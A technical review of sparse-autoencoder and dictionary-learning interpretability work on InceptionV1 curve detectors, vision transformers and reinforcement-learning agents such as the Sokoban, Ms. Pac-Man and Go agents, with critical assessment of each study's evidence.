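Gorton showed the latents the same kind of artificial curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used, and plotted the responses of latents and neurons on the same scale, in standard deviations. Some latents closely matched known curve neurons. Others peaked at orientations where the neurons leave a gap, and these are the evidence for new curve detectors. Because the program that draws each curve sets its orientation, identifying what a latent responded to didn't require human judgment.

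The comparison also works as a rough channel baseline. A double curve neuron may respond to a curve in one of the gaps, but it responds to a very different curve too, so it cannot serve as a detector for that orientation. Some interpretable latents in InceptionV1 have no matching channel, whereas every latent that researchers could interpret in the Sokoban agent had one.

However, the plots show only a selection of the new latents, and Gorton gives no precision or recall for them on photographs. Neuron 379 looked much cleaner on drawings than on photographs, and the latents may too. Gorton also did not remove or amplify any latent to see whether later layers respond as they would to a curve.

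Gorton's wider claim, that the dictionaries contain interpretable latents with no counterpart among the neurons, is based on visual inspection. Gorton presents one latent from each layer next to the neuron most similar to it. The conv2d1 example responds to a brightness gradient. Neuron 44 is the neuron most involved in representing it, and earlier researchers had been unable to categorise that neuron. The dictionary splits it into latents for gradients of various orientations, for colour contrast and for striped patterns. In mixed3b, one neuron responds most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side, and the dictionary has separate latents for boundaries in general and for the edge of fur.

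These examples are persuasive, but Gorton chose them. Nobody rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which, as one of the researchers behind *Towards Monosemanticity* had done for a language model. Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and expects the examples to be representative, but does not try to show that they are.

Neuron 359, the best example of a split neuron, falls somewhere in between. It is a double curve detector, and its three most strongly weighted latents are a detector for each of the two curves and the combined latent described earlier in connection with the L1 penalty. Gorton suspected that the combined latent was a failure of the autoencoder. The latent weakened under higher penalties, which supports the suspicion, though a higher penalty can also weaken a latent that represents something real. The experiment is also a small stability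 test, because the original dictionary and the two with higher penalties all contained recognisable versions of the same three latents.

### One circle or many features

Orientation is a continuous variable, and the network may represent it as a position on a closed loop in activation space. An autoencoder would then cover the loop with atoms, as a polygon approximates a circle, and the number of atoms would depend on the autoencoder. The new curve latents may therefore be points on this loop, even though they look like separate features that were hidden in the neurons.

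The simplest case is a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions, on which a curve at angle $\theta$ has the activation vector $x = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Suppose the dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced atoms and only one may be active. If the nearest atom is at an angle $\delta$ from $x$, the best coefficient is $\cos\delta$, and the remaining error has length $\sin\delta$. The worst curve lies halfway between two atoms, where $\delta = 180°/n$, so

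$$\text{largest residual} = \sin\!\left(\frac{180°}{n}\right).$$

| Atoms | Largest residual | Variance explained | Largest L1 norm with two active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.38 | 95.0% | 1.082 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 98.7% | 1.020 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 99.7% | 1.005 |

The third column averages over all orientations. Each doubling of the dictionary cuts the squared error to about a quarter, however large the dictionary already is. A researcher who trained the three dictionaries would report 8, 16 and 32 monosemantic curve detectors, each with a narrow range of preferred orientations, although the network has the same single circle in every case.

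Allowing two active atoms removes the error, since any point on the circle is a weighted sum of its two neighbouring atoms. But adding atoms still lowers the L1 penalty. Halfway between two atoms, the two activations add up to $1/\cos(180°/n)$, which approaches 1 as the atoms move closer together. The last column of the table shows how quickly the gain from adding atoms shrinks. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports the same behaviour in autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents trained on points from a circle. The larger autoencoders divided the circle into shorter arcs and reached a slightly lower loss.

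On this view, Gorton's finding is real but needs a different description. The activations carry information about curves at orientations that the ten neurons don't cover, and a linear encoder can read it. This does not show that the network has a distinct feature for curves at, say, 80°, any more than for curves at 83°. Which features count as "missing" also depends on the size of the dictionary, because a larger one might reveal gaps in the smaller one too.

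It also affects the stability test. If 16 atoms are evenly spaced on a circle, rotating them all by half the spacing between neighbours gives a different dictionary with the same loss. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest that this explains some of the instability of language model dictionaries, and that steering with a single latent works poorly because each latent covers only a small patch of a curved surface. They say a dictionary captures such a surface when a few atoms span the space containing it and stay active across the whole surface, and tiles it when different atoms cover different regions. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they mostly found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping latents for each variable. For the days of the week, for example, latents were selective for particular days.

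### How far the tiling goes

If tiling always pays, common features could use up a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to spend on each feature $i$, which occurs with frequency $p_i$, so that the total loss $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$ is as small as possible. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of different features in a dictionary of $N$ latents grows only as

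$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features, because most of the extra latents divide features the smaller dictionary had already found into finer ones. Curves would probably be divided this way, since one curve detector alone, neuron 379, fires in about a tenth of cases.

Michaud and colleagues also give the best argument against this worry. Tiling worked on a circle of fixed radius. But when they let the vectors' length vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if some curves were fainter than others, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. A circle lies in two dimensions, so this means about four latents, one for each direction along the two axes.

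The ReLU probably explains the difference. A latent that fires only within 22.5° of its atom needs a threshold of $\cos 22.5° \approx 0.92$ for a vector of length 1. A vector of length 2 exceeds the same threshold up to 62° away, and one of length 0.9 never reaches it. The arcs where latents fire therefore overlap for strong curves and vanish for faint ones. A TopK autoencoder ranks the latents, and lengthening the vector does not change the ranking when the latents have no biases. The Sokoban dictionaries used TopK, so they may be more prone to tiling than Gorton's.

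Gorton's dictionary contains many narrowly tuned curve latents, even though real curves vary in strength and Gorton used an L1 penalty. One possible reason is that the loop is not flat. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured its shape in *Structuring Sparsity*, using a dictionary whose units are blocks of several directions. The activation of a block is a vector $z_g$ of up to 16 numbers, and the dictionary keeps the blocks with the largest length $\lVert z_g \rVert$. The length indicates how strongly something is present, and the individual numbers indicate which variant it is. The numbers can be negative because there is no ReLU.

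One block in InceptionV1 stayed active for curves of every orientation. Fel and colleagues rotated an artificial curve through 360° and split the block's output into harmonics, components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on during the rotation. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180°. Fel and colleagues link it to neurons in some of the earlier layers that respond at two orientations 180° apart.

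Each harmonic needs two dimensions, so the first three fill six. If the rule of two latents per dimension holds here, about a dozen curve latents would be enough, and a larger dictionary would add few useful ones. Under pure tiling, the number would keep growing with dictionary size. Counting the curve latents in dictionaries of several sizes could distinguish the two. Michaud and colleagues trained a dictionary of 7,680 latents, 16 per channel, on mixed3b and found that a meaningful fraction had a near-duplicate. That looks like tiling, but the near-duplicates could also be plain copies, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage because splitting an activation between two identical atoms does not increase the penalty.

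Fel and colleagues go further and call the many curve latents an artefact of the method and "not a property of the network". This seems too strong, because the ten neurons also divide orientation among themselves, without an autoencoder. InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, and the weights of the next layer act on individual neurons, so this division is part of how the network computes. The loop and its tiling by neurons can both be accurate descriptions. The dictionary adds a finer division, whose boundaries the network may not use. One could test the loop as a unit by moving an activation along it and checking whether later layers respond as they do to a rotated curve.

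### Grouping latents by symmetry

If many latents are rotated versions of each other, a method that identifies the rotations would let researchers describe a whole family at once. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) builds the rotations into the training. The method makes 32 versions of each image: 16 rotations in steps of 22.5° and a mirror image of each. It then records the mixed3b activation vector at the same point of the picture in every version, following the point as the image turns. A circular mask excludes points near the edge.

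The encoder reads only the vector $x_0$ from the original image, while the decoder has to predict all 32 vectors:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x_0 + b_e), \qquad \hat{x}_g = W_g f + b_g \quad \text{for each transformation } g .$$

The loss is the squared error over all 32 predictions, plus the usual L1 penalty with atom lengths included. An atom now has 32 blocks of 480 numbers, one block for each version of the image, for a total of 15,360. It describes both the pattern that makes the latent fire and how the network's response to that pattern changes as the image turns.

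Rotating an atom means moving its blocks along by one or more places, without changing the numbers inside them. Gorton defines the similarity of two latents as

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\ \cos\big(d_i,\ g(d_j)\big),$$

the cosine similarity after the best of the 32 transformations. Take a latent for curves that bulge upwards and another for curves that bulge to the right. Their atoms differ as they stand, but if the network treats the two orientations alike, moving the blocks of one atom by four places, or 90°, makes them match.

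Comparing the blocks within one atom reveals the symmetry of a single latent. The blocks of a curve latent match again only after a full turn, while those of a line latent also match after half a turn. This part of the analysis is automatic and gives the expected answer for shapes whose symmetry is known.

Gorton also used the similarities to map all the latents, which fell into clusters such as curves or "divots and corners". An ordinary autoencoder for the same layer gave clusters with much less distinct borders. However, the crosscoder's latents could match under any of 32 transformations, while the ordinary latents had to match as they were, so part of the improvement may come from the similarity measure rather than the new dictionary. Gorton had earlier tried comparing ordinary latents by their responses to transformed images, which would be a fairer comparison, but does not report the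 results.

The clusters also largely match families of neurons researchers had already proposed, but this is weak confirmation. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, which lists such families, calls many of them "categories of convenience" and says that some neurons got only a few minutes of attention.

The crosscoder partly solves the tiling problem. It can show that a set of curve latents is one family, which is more informative than a list of separate features. But the encoder still has a separate latent for each range of orientations, so their number still depends partly on the dictionary size. The method also covers only transformations that a researcher chooses in advance and can apply to the input. Rotation is an obvious choice for curves, but no similarly simple operation changes the degree of danger to a king.

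### From photographs to game boards

InceptionV1 has to distinguish many kinds of objects in more than a million photographs. Mixed3b has 480 channels, 15 times as many as a layer of the Sokoban agent, and its double curve neurons suggest that even 480 are not enough. The Sokoban agent may have more channels than its task requires. If superposition arises from competition for channels, a dictionary should help in the classifier and add little in the agent, which is what the two studies found.

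Unlike the classifier, the Sokoban agent has memory and gates, which may have led it to keep its plans in separate channels. The researchers also looked for different things. Gorton presented latents that lacked a clear counterpart among the neurons, while Taufeeque and colleagues collected the latents they could interpret and then checked for matching channels. Most latents in the classifier could have a matching channel despite Gorton's examples. A proper comparison would draw latents at random from both networks and report how often the best channel does as well as the latent.

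Curve detectors are also far from anything like a plan, since they sit in an early layer and represent what is visible. In a game with few visual patterns, an agent may not need general shape detectors. The early layers of the CoinRun agent seemed to have memorised combinations of colours instead. Gorton's result is therefore most relevant to the early layers of policies that take varied, realistic images as input.

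The tiling problem carries over to policy networks only where they represent something continuous along a curved path. Sokoban has four directions of movement, so four atoms can match them exactly. The number of pieces that attack a square in chess is graded, but a network can represent it by the length along one direction, which a single atom covers. The time until a planned push is a more likely case of tiling. The Sokoban agent has short-term and long-term channels for it, and a large dictionary could divide the time into many more stages than the agent distinguishes. Grouping atoms into blocks would avoid this, though Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, themselves doubt that block sparsity is the right assumption everywhere.

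Group crosscoders might even work better on some games than on photographs. A Sokoban level stays valid under the four rotations and four reflections of a square, as long as one relabels the moves to match. A quarter turn also maps squares exactly onto squares, so the crosscoder needs no mask. If the agent treats all directions alike, latents for boxes moving up, down, left and right should form a single family. The offsets in its channels would complicate this. If the agent stores "up" one square to the left of the box, then after a quarter turn clockwise, "right" should be one square above it. But the agent may store "right" somewhere else, and a crosscoder that follows one square through the rotation would miss the match. Other games have fewer symmetries. Gravity rules out rotations in CoinRun, and in chess even a left-right reflection changes the rules for castling.

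## Later layers and other image classifiers

The later layers of an image classifier respond to whole objects and animals, so they are a closer comparison for a policy network than curve detectors are. However, there is less evidence about these layers, and much recent work on image models uses transformers instead of convolutional networks.

### Animals and branches in InceptionV1

After mixed3b, InceptionV1 has seven more layers with parallel branches: mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. The network averages the output of mixed5b over all positions and computes its class scores from the average. Gorton described a preliminary exploration of mixed5b in a 2024 blog post. According to Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), the autoencoder extracted interpretable latents from polysemantic neurons, and Gorton traced a circuit, a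 set of connected features, from mixed5a to mixed5b.

Gorton also measured the 5×5 branch's share of each atom in two later layers. If branches specialise, each holds particular kinds of features. In mixed4e, the atoms were distributed much as in mixed3b. In mixed5b, only a small fraction were strongly concentrated, and most were spread across branches. A dictionary trained on a single branch of mixed5b would therefore capture only fragments of most features.

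Bozoukov trained one dictionary on each of the five mixed4 layers, with all branches included. Each dictionary has 16 latents per channel, or 8,192 to 13,312 in total, and a TopK cap of 32 active latents. This is much sparser relative to the number of channels than the Sokoban dictionary, which allowed eight active latents for 32 channels. To prevent dead latents, Bozoukov used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. This removes the freedom to set them separately, which Bricken and colleagues had used to reduce false readings between similar atoms.

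The training data were the ten activation vectors with the largest norms from each ImageNet image. Each autoencoder was trained on about a billion vectors, so each distinct vector must have appeared around 80 times. Gorton's sampling favoured strong activations but could still select weak ones. Bozoukov's rule excludes them, so applying the latents to the rest of an image is extrapolation.

Bozoukov interpreted latents using images that activate them to varying degrees and feature visualisations, which were often very abstract in these layers. Latents concentrated in the 5×5 branch respond to complex geometric shapes in mixed4a, animals in particular poses in mixed4b, a mixture of poses and general animal features in mixed4c, and particular species in mixed4d and mixed4e. Colour latents in mixed4d draw heavily on the 1×1 branch, which is plausible because detecting a colour does not require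 information from neighbouring positions.

The strength of the specialisation is harder to judge. For latents that respond to animal parts in mixed4d, Bozoukov reports that the 5×5 branch holds 40% to 60% of the atom. If this figure is a ratio of vector lengths, as the description suggests, an atom spread evenly over all channels would score $\sqrt{64/528} \approx 0.35$, even though the branch supplies only 64 of the layer's 528 channels, or 12%. The lower end of the reported range would then indicate almost no specialisation.

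Bozoukov's example of a circuit has similar problems. Two mixed4b latents, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right, lead to a mixed4c latent, which in turn leads to mixed4d latents for white fluffy fur and dogs' legs. Bozoukov describes the mixed4c latent once as detecting animal faces and once as detecting animals near the bottom of the image. To trace circuits, Bozoukov removes the whole activation vector most related to a latent, finds the vector in the next layer that changes most, and looks for the latent closest to that vector. Removing a whole vector also removes everything else stored at that position, so the change may be unrelated to the original latent.

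These examples make it plausible that dictionaries find nameable features in later layers too, but Bozoukov does not report precision and recall or compare the features with the best channels. Such a comparison would also be harder than for curves, because no simple program can draw a dog at every angle and label which parts are visible.

### One factorisation, several constraints

Like k-means, principal component analysis and NMF, a sparse autoencoder approximates activation vectors by sums of atoms, and the methods differ only in their constraints. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write the shared problem as a matrix factorisation. Let the rows of $A$ be activation vectors, the rows of $D$ the atoms, and the rows of $Z$ the coefficients, or codes. All the methods then look for

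$$\min_{Z,D}\ \lVert A - ZD \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the norm adds up the squared errors of all entries.

A small example shows how much the constraints on $Z$ and $D$ matter. Suppose a layer has two channels and the data are three vectors, (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2).

| Method | Constraint | Atoms | Code for (2, 2) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, 2 atoms | One atom per vector, with coefficient 1 | (2, 1), (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 2 |
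| Principal components, 2 atoms | Perpendicular atoms | (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) | (2.83, 0) | 0 |
| NMF, 2 atoms | No negative numbers | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| SAE, 3 atoms, $k = 1$ | At most one active latent | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0, 2.83) | 0 |

Three of the methods reconstruct the data perfectly but represent the third vector differently. NMF represents it as two features that occur together, and the sparse autoencoder represents it as a third feature, so reconstruction error cannot show which is right. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) calls this non-identifiability and proposes using concepts that people have labelled as a partial reference. It tests whether a few of a dictionary's atoms, added with non-negative weights, can reproduce the direction that a supervised model learned for each concept.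 Without the limit to a few atoms, a dictionary would pass just by covering the space well. In two dimensions, for example, four atoms pointing left, right, up and down can reproduce any direction.

The shared notation also allows the methods to be compared on the same scale. Fel and colleagues plotted reconstruction error against sparsity for four image models, including one convolutional model, ConvNeXt. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations better than the older methods at the same sparsity. They also scale more easily, because they learn from small batches by ordinary gradient descent. NMF searches for the codes in steps, each of which resembles a linear layer followed by a ReLU, so the full search acts like an encoder with many layers.

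NMF nevertheless suited older convolutional classifiers, because their ReLUs make the activations non-negative. The CRAFT method, which Fel, Picard and colleagues published in 2023, factorised the activations of image crops from a single class and estimated how much each factor matters to the classifier's output. It could also split a factor into simpler ones by repeating the factorisation in an earlier layer. CRAFT closely resembles the work on AlphaZero and CoinRun, and produces a similarly short list of factors to inspect. Because it works on one class at a time, it needs fewer factors than a dictionary for the whole network, but a feature shared by several classes can appear as a separate factor in each. Newer networks often have negative activations, so Fel and colleagues replaced NMF in their comparison with variants that allow negative numbers in the atoms.

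### Atoms made from data

As in language models, retraining an autoencoder with a new random seed changes many of its atoms. Fel and colleagues suspect that this happens because an ordinary atom can point anywhere, including directions far from any activation vector. Their archetypal autoencoder therefore builds each atom as a weighted average of data points:

$$D = WA, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1 .$$

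All such averages lie in the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every point. For the three vectors in the table, the hull is a triangle. The atom (2, 1) is allowed because it is halfway between (2, 0) and (2, 2), but the second principal component, (0.71, −0.71), is not allowed at any length.

With many millions of vectors, $W$ would be far too large. Fel and colleagues therefore reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres $C$ with k-means and learn only the weights on those. They also allow a small correction $\Lambda$ to each atom, with its length limited by a constant $\delta$:

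$$D = WC + \Lambda .$$

The correction lets the autoencoder reconstruct about as well as an unconstrained one, but training requires considerable resources. For a ConvNeXt dictionary with 10,240 atoms of 2,048 numbers each, an ordinary decoder has about 21 million weights, while $W$ alone has about 328 million.

Fel and colleagues measure stability by matching the atoms of two dictionaries one to one so as to maximize the average cosine similarity, and they report that average. They compared four runs that differed only in random seed. The values below are for dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2, a vision transformer.

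| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with TopK | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Archetypal SAE with correction | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The study provides much less evidence for convolutional networks. ConvNeXt shows the same general pattern, but only in a chart without printed values, and the study reports no stability figures for ResNet, its older convolutional network. The numbers in the table should therefore not be applied to a convolutional policy.

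Fel and colleagues take a stability of 0.54 to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the atoms return and half are new, but it could equally mean that every atom returns rotated by about 57°. Someone who wants to edit an agent's activations could still use half of the dictionary in the first case, but possibly none of it in the second.

The high stability of the archetypal version may have causes other than the constraint. In the published code, atom $i$ starts as cluster centre $i$ in every run. If the runs shared one set of centres, they all began with the same dictionary, whereas ordinary autoencoders usually start from random atoms. Starting an ordinary TopK autoencoder from the same centres would show how much of the gain comes from the starting point.

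The constraint may also be weaker than it looks. Fel and colleagues standardise the activations before training. If this gives every channel a mean of zero, the hull surrounds the origin, and an atom can point in any direction as long as it is short enough. Even for identical data, their theoretical bound on the difference between two dictionaries permits any two dictionaries within the hull.

The archetypal atoms also resemble one another more than the TopK atoms do. A single direction accounts for about 17% of their combined squared length, compared with less than 1% for the TopK dictionary. This shared direction raises the similarity of any two atoms, matched or not, and the stability score does not correct for it. The effect cannot explain a score of 0.927 by itself, but it makes the gap between the methods harder to interpret.

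### Agreement with the classifier

A dictionary can be perfectly reproducible and still miss the directions the network uses. Fel and colleagues tested for this in the final layer, where each class has a weight vector that determines its score. For each class, they found the atom most similar to that vector, then averaged the similarities across classes. For this test, they reported figures for convolutional networks.

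| Network | Dictionary | 512 atoms | About 32,000 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | TopK | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| ConvNeXt | Archetypal, $\delta = 1$ | 0.117 | 0.558 |
| ResNet | TopK | 0.230 | 0.313 |
| ResNet | Archetypal, $\delta = 1$ | 0.615 | 0.621 |

The flat result for TopK on ConvNeXt is better than chance, since the best of 32,000 random directions in 2,048 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.09 to a given vector. The trained atoms are still far from the classifier's directions. However, a class may depend on several features at once, such as wings, wheels and sky, which a good dictionary would represent separately. No single atom would then match the class vector, although a sum of a few might.

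The test also favours atoms built from data. In a trained classifier, the final activations for images of one class tend to cluster roughly in the direction of that class's weights, so cluster centres start out close to the directions being tested for. The ResNet figures are another reason for caution, because a high average evidently does not require a separate atom for each class. With 512 atoms for 1,000 classes, many classes must share their best atom, yet the score is almost as high as with 32,000 atoms.

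### What pooling removes

Many studies of image models train the dictionary on one vector per image instead of one per position. For a convolutional network, this usually means averaging the activations over the $P$ positions of the grid, an operation called pooling:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} x_p .$$

Pooling most obviously removes location, since a latent trained on $\bar{x}$ has no heatmap. It also removes information about which features occur together. For example, a two-square Sokoban board could have one channel for boxes and one for targets. If a box stands on a target and the other square is empty, the vectors are (1, 1) and (0, 0). If the box and the target are on separate squares, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only the first board is solved, but both have the average (0.5, 0.5), so no dictionary trained on the average can distinguish them.

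Averaging over positions also weakens the signal from small objects. On a 7×7 grid, a feature with strength 4.9 at one position and zero elsewhere contributes 0.1 to the average, the same as a feature with strength 0.1 at every position. The average is also less sparse than the activations at each position, because it combines features that occur in different parts of the image. If 32 latents are active at each of 49 positions, up to 1,568 different latents contribute to the average. A dictionary trained on averages with a cap of 32 active latents would have to merge many of them or leave them out.

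These losses are one-sided. If a per-position dictionary reconstructs every $x_p$, the average of its codes reconstructs $\bar{x}$, because the decoder is linear. Running the encoder on $\bar{x}$ does not give that average, because the ReLU is nonlinear. For example, a latent with a threshold of 0.5 that receives inputs of 1 and 0 at two positions has activations of 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. Given the average input of 0.5, it outputs 0, because the input does not exceed the threshold.

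How much pooling matters depends on what the network does next. InceptionV1 and ResNet average their last grid and then apply a linear layer, so the average used to train a dictionary contains everything that affects the class scores. The Sokoban agent applies separate weights to each square, so pooling keeps the counts that predict the agent's value but discards the location of the next push.

### Usefulness in convolutional models

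For another benchmark, Fel and colleagues made images of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained dictionaries on the pooled activations with exactly one latent per object. The score for each object is the accuracy of the latent that best detects it. On ResNet, the TopK autoencoder averaged 81.5%, and the archetypal autoencoder with correction averaged 96.0%.

The first of these figures is less impressive than it seems, because a latent that never fires is correct whenever its object is absent, which is 80% of the time with 20 objects and 56% with nine. The archetypal result is a clear improvement, but much of the difficulty comes from pooling. The four objects occupy different parts of the image, so a per-position dictionary would have received many vectors dominated by a single object.

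Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested whether latents make better inputs for a classifier than the original vectors. They trained autoencoders on one vector per ImageNet image, then fitted one linear classifier to the latents and another to the original vectors. The test images included new photographs, sketches, deliberately difficult images and artistic renditions. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly, with DINOv2 for comparison.

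| Test images | ResNet | ResNet latents | DINOv2 | DINOv2 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 80.1 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 83.8 |
| New photographs | 68.6 | 66.4 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Sketches | 28.8 | 25.4 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| Difficult images | 5.0 | 2.6 | 58.2 | 61.8 |
| Artistic renditions | 27.3 | 23.2 | 75.2 | 66.3 |

The latents made the classifier worse on all five sets for ResNet, the only convolutional model in the comparison, but helped on four of the five for DINOv2. The paper's general claim that sparse autoencoders improve generalisation to unfamiliar images therefore does not hold for ResNet.

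Olson and colleagues suspect that ResNet's features are too specific to ImageNet, the only data it was trained on. The penalty may also be a cause, because all the reported autoencoders used the same $\lambda$ of 0.5, which enforces a different degree of sparsity in each model unless the activations have the same scale. ResNet's training also optimised its final vector for a linear classifier on the same classes, so a dictionary can improve the classification only a little but worsen it a lot. These results show that the latents are a poor replacement for the original vector, not that they are uninterpretable.

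All the evidence on steering comes from transformers. Olson and colleagues changed the output of an image generator by editing latents in its text encoder, a transformer that does not process images. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, edited the features of vision transformers along dictionary atoms. The most striking examples in the archetypal study, such as a latent that fires on barbers but not on their customers, also come from a vision transformer, DINOv2.

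For a classifier that ends in an average and a linear layer, part of the causal test needs no experiment. Raising latent $i$ of the last grid by an amount $a$ at one position changes the score of class $c$ by

$$\frac{a\,(w_c \cdot d_i)}{P},$$

where $w_c$ is the class's weight vector and $d_i$ the latent's atom. In mixed5b, which has 49 positions, a latent with $w_c \cdot d_i = 2$ raises the score by 0.2 if one increases it by 4.9 at a single position, and by 9.8 if one does so everywhere. One could compute this for every latent and class and check whether a latent named after dogs' ears mainly raises the scores of dogs. No such shortcut exists for the Sokoban agent, where the effect of the same edit would depend on the square and on the rest of the board.

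## Dictionaries on other trained agents, from small Q-networks to robots

The Sokoban dictionaries added nothing to the network's channels, while dictionaries for language models contained many latents that no single neuron matches. The difference could come from convolution, the small size of the agent and its game, or training a network to choose actions. Studies of agents with other architectures help to separate these explanations, but the studies also differ in what a single activation vector describes, which limits the latents a dictionary can contain.

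| Agent | Network | One vector describes | Dictionary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Convolutional, with memory | One square | 512 to 2,048 latents |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Convolutional, then dense | The whole screen | 2,048 latents |
| Go on a 7×7 board | Convolutional, then dense | The whole board | 64 clusters |
| Rule-discovery game | Transformer | One part of a decision | At least 8,721 latents |
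| Robot arms | Transformers | An image patch, a word or part of a movement, or an average of these | 1,024 to 32,768 latents |

### Dead latents in a Q-network

A deep Q-network estimates, for each action, how much reward the agent will collect if it takes that action next. For *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (2025), DuPlessie trained 24 such networks on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man and one autoencoder for each. The paper comes from MIT PRIMES, a research programme for school students, and its sample of 24 pairs is small.

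The networks have three convolutional layers, three dense layers and fewer than 880,000 parameters. However, the autoencoders take their input from a dense layer of 512 units, so the study does not test dictionaries on convolutional layers. Each autoencoder has 2,048 latents and keeps 50 of them active.

Because each vector encodes the whole screen, the latents represent places as well as objects. One is most active when the player leaves the bottom right corner after eating a power-up. DuPlessie describes another in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, an earlier version with a single network, that fires when the player moves left along the bottom edge. Like an autoencoder on a flattened grid, these dictionaries need a separate latent for each place.

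Between 70% and 85% of the latents never fired in 2,500 test games. DuPlessie compares this with 10% to 50% dead or nearly dead latents in earlier work on language models, although the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 65%. In 17 of the 24 dictionaries, fewer than 512 latents were live, which is fewer than one per unit of the layer. The live latents fire often. If 410 are live and 50 are active at once, the average live latent fires on 12% of frames. DuPlessie considers latents that fire more than about 10% of the time unlikely to be interpretable.

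One live latent fires in two unrelated situations, when the player heads for a power-up in the top right corner and when an edible ghost is nearby. DuPlessie finds this puzzling because the dictionary has many dead latents that could represent one of these situations. But dead latents rarely recover without help, even where they would be useful, and DuPlessie mentions no step for reviving them.

The networks' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. Networks with a moderate number of live latents tended to score best, and a quadratic curve in that number explained 33% of the variation in score (p = 0.015). DuPlessie suggests that the autoencoders may capture something like the true number of features the game requires.

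The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The significance test compares the curve with a flat line, so it does not show that the relationship bends. DuPlessie also trained only one autoencoder per network, so it is unclear how much the number of live latents would vary between random seeds. The score may also affect the number of live latents, because an agent that dies early sees fewer situations and gives its autoencoder less varied data.

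### One cluster for each Go board

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, tested whether K-means, a dictionary with only one active atom per vector, is detailed enough for playing Go on a 7×7 board. The agents' encoder has three convolutional layers, flattens the last grid and ends in a dense layer of 128 numbers. K-means replaces this vector $x$ with the number of the nearest of 64 cluster centres $\mu_k$:

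$$c = \arg\min_k \lVert x - \mu_k \rVert_2$$

Pravetz then trained a new policy that takes only $c$ as input. This policy is in effect a table with 64 rows, each giving a probability for each of 50 moves. For an agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the table won 99.1% of games against the Go program GnuGo, while the original agent won 98.5%.

The win rate is weak evidence about what the 64 clusters represent, because beating GnuGo on this small board requires almost no information about the position. A second agent, trained to imitate GnuGo, has an encoder that assigns every board to the same cluster, yet its table still wins 98% of games. Its policy has the same preferences on every board, and it presumably works through a fixed list of moves as points fill up.

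Pravetz also replaced the cluster on each of 500 boards with five alternatives, one at a time, and the chosen move changed in 69.4% of cases. Because the new policy's only input is the cluster, this measures how often two rows of the table prefer different moves. It does not show that the original agent uses the clusters.

Another test replaced the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever the position belonged to a particular cluster. Doing this for a cluster that covers 15.4% of positions lowered the win rate from 100% to 51.8%, while doing it for the most common cluster, which covers 33.0%, lowered it only to 90.6%. How often an atom is active is therefore a poor guide to how much the moves in those positions matter.

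To transfer a policy, Pravetz matched the clusters of two agents one to one by cosine similarity and copied the first agent's table to the second. The second agent's encoder then selected rows from the copied table. Two of the six pairs clearly beat GnuGo. A Q-network won 69.5% of games with the PPO agent's table and 76.4% with the imitation agent's, while a random player wins 3.5%.

The better of these results comes from an agent that used only one row of its table, so what transferred was probably a fixed preference for certain moves. The matching is also doubtful, because the units of two separately trained dense layers have no common order, so the similarity between their cluster centres means little. The average similarity after matching was at most 0.045. In a separate comparison using the PPO agent's table, the win rate with random matchings averaged 48.4%, with individual results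 from 0% to 96%. The win rate with Pravetz's matching was 68.8%, which was not significantly better.

The clusters also depend on the random seed. When Pravetz repeated the clustering on the same vectors, the adjusted Rand index was 0.214. This index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

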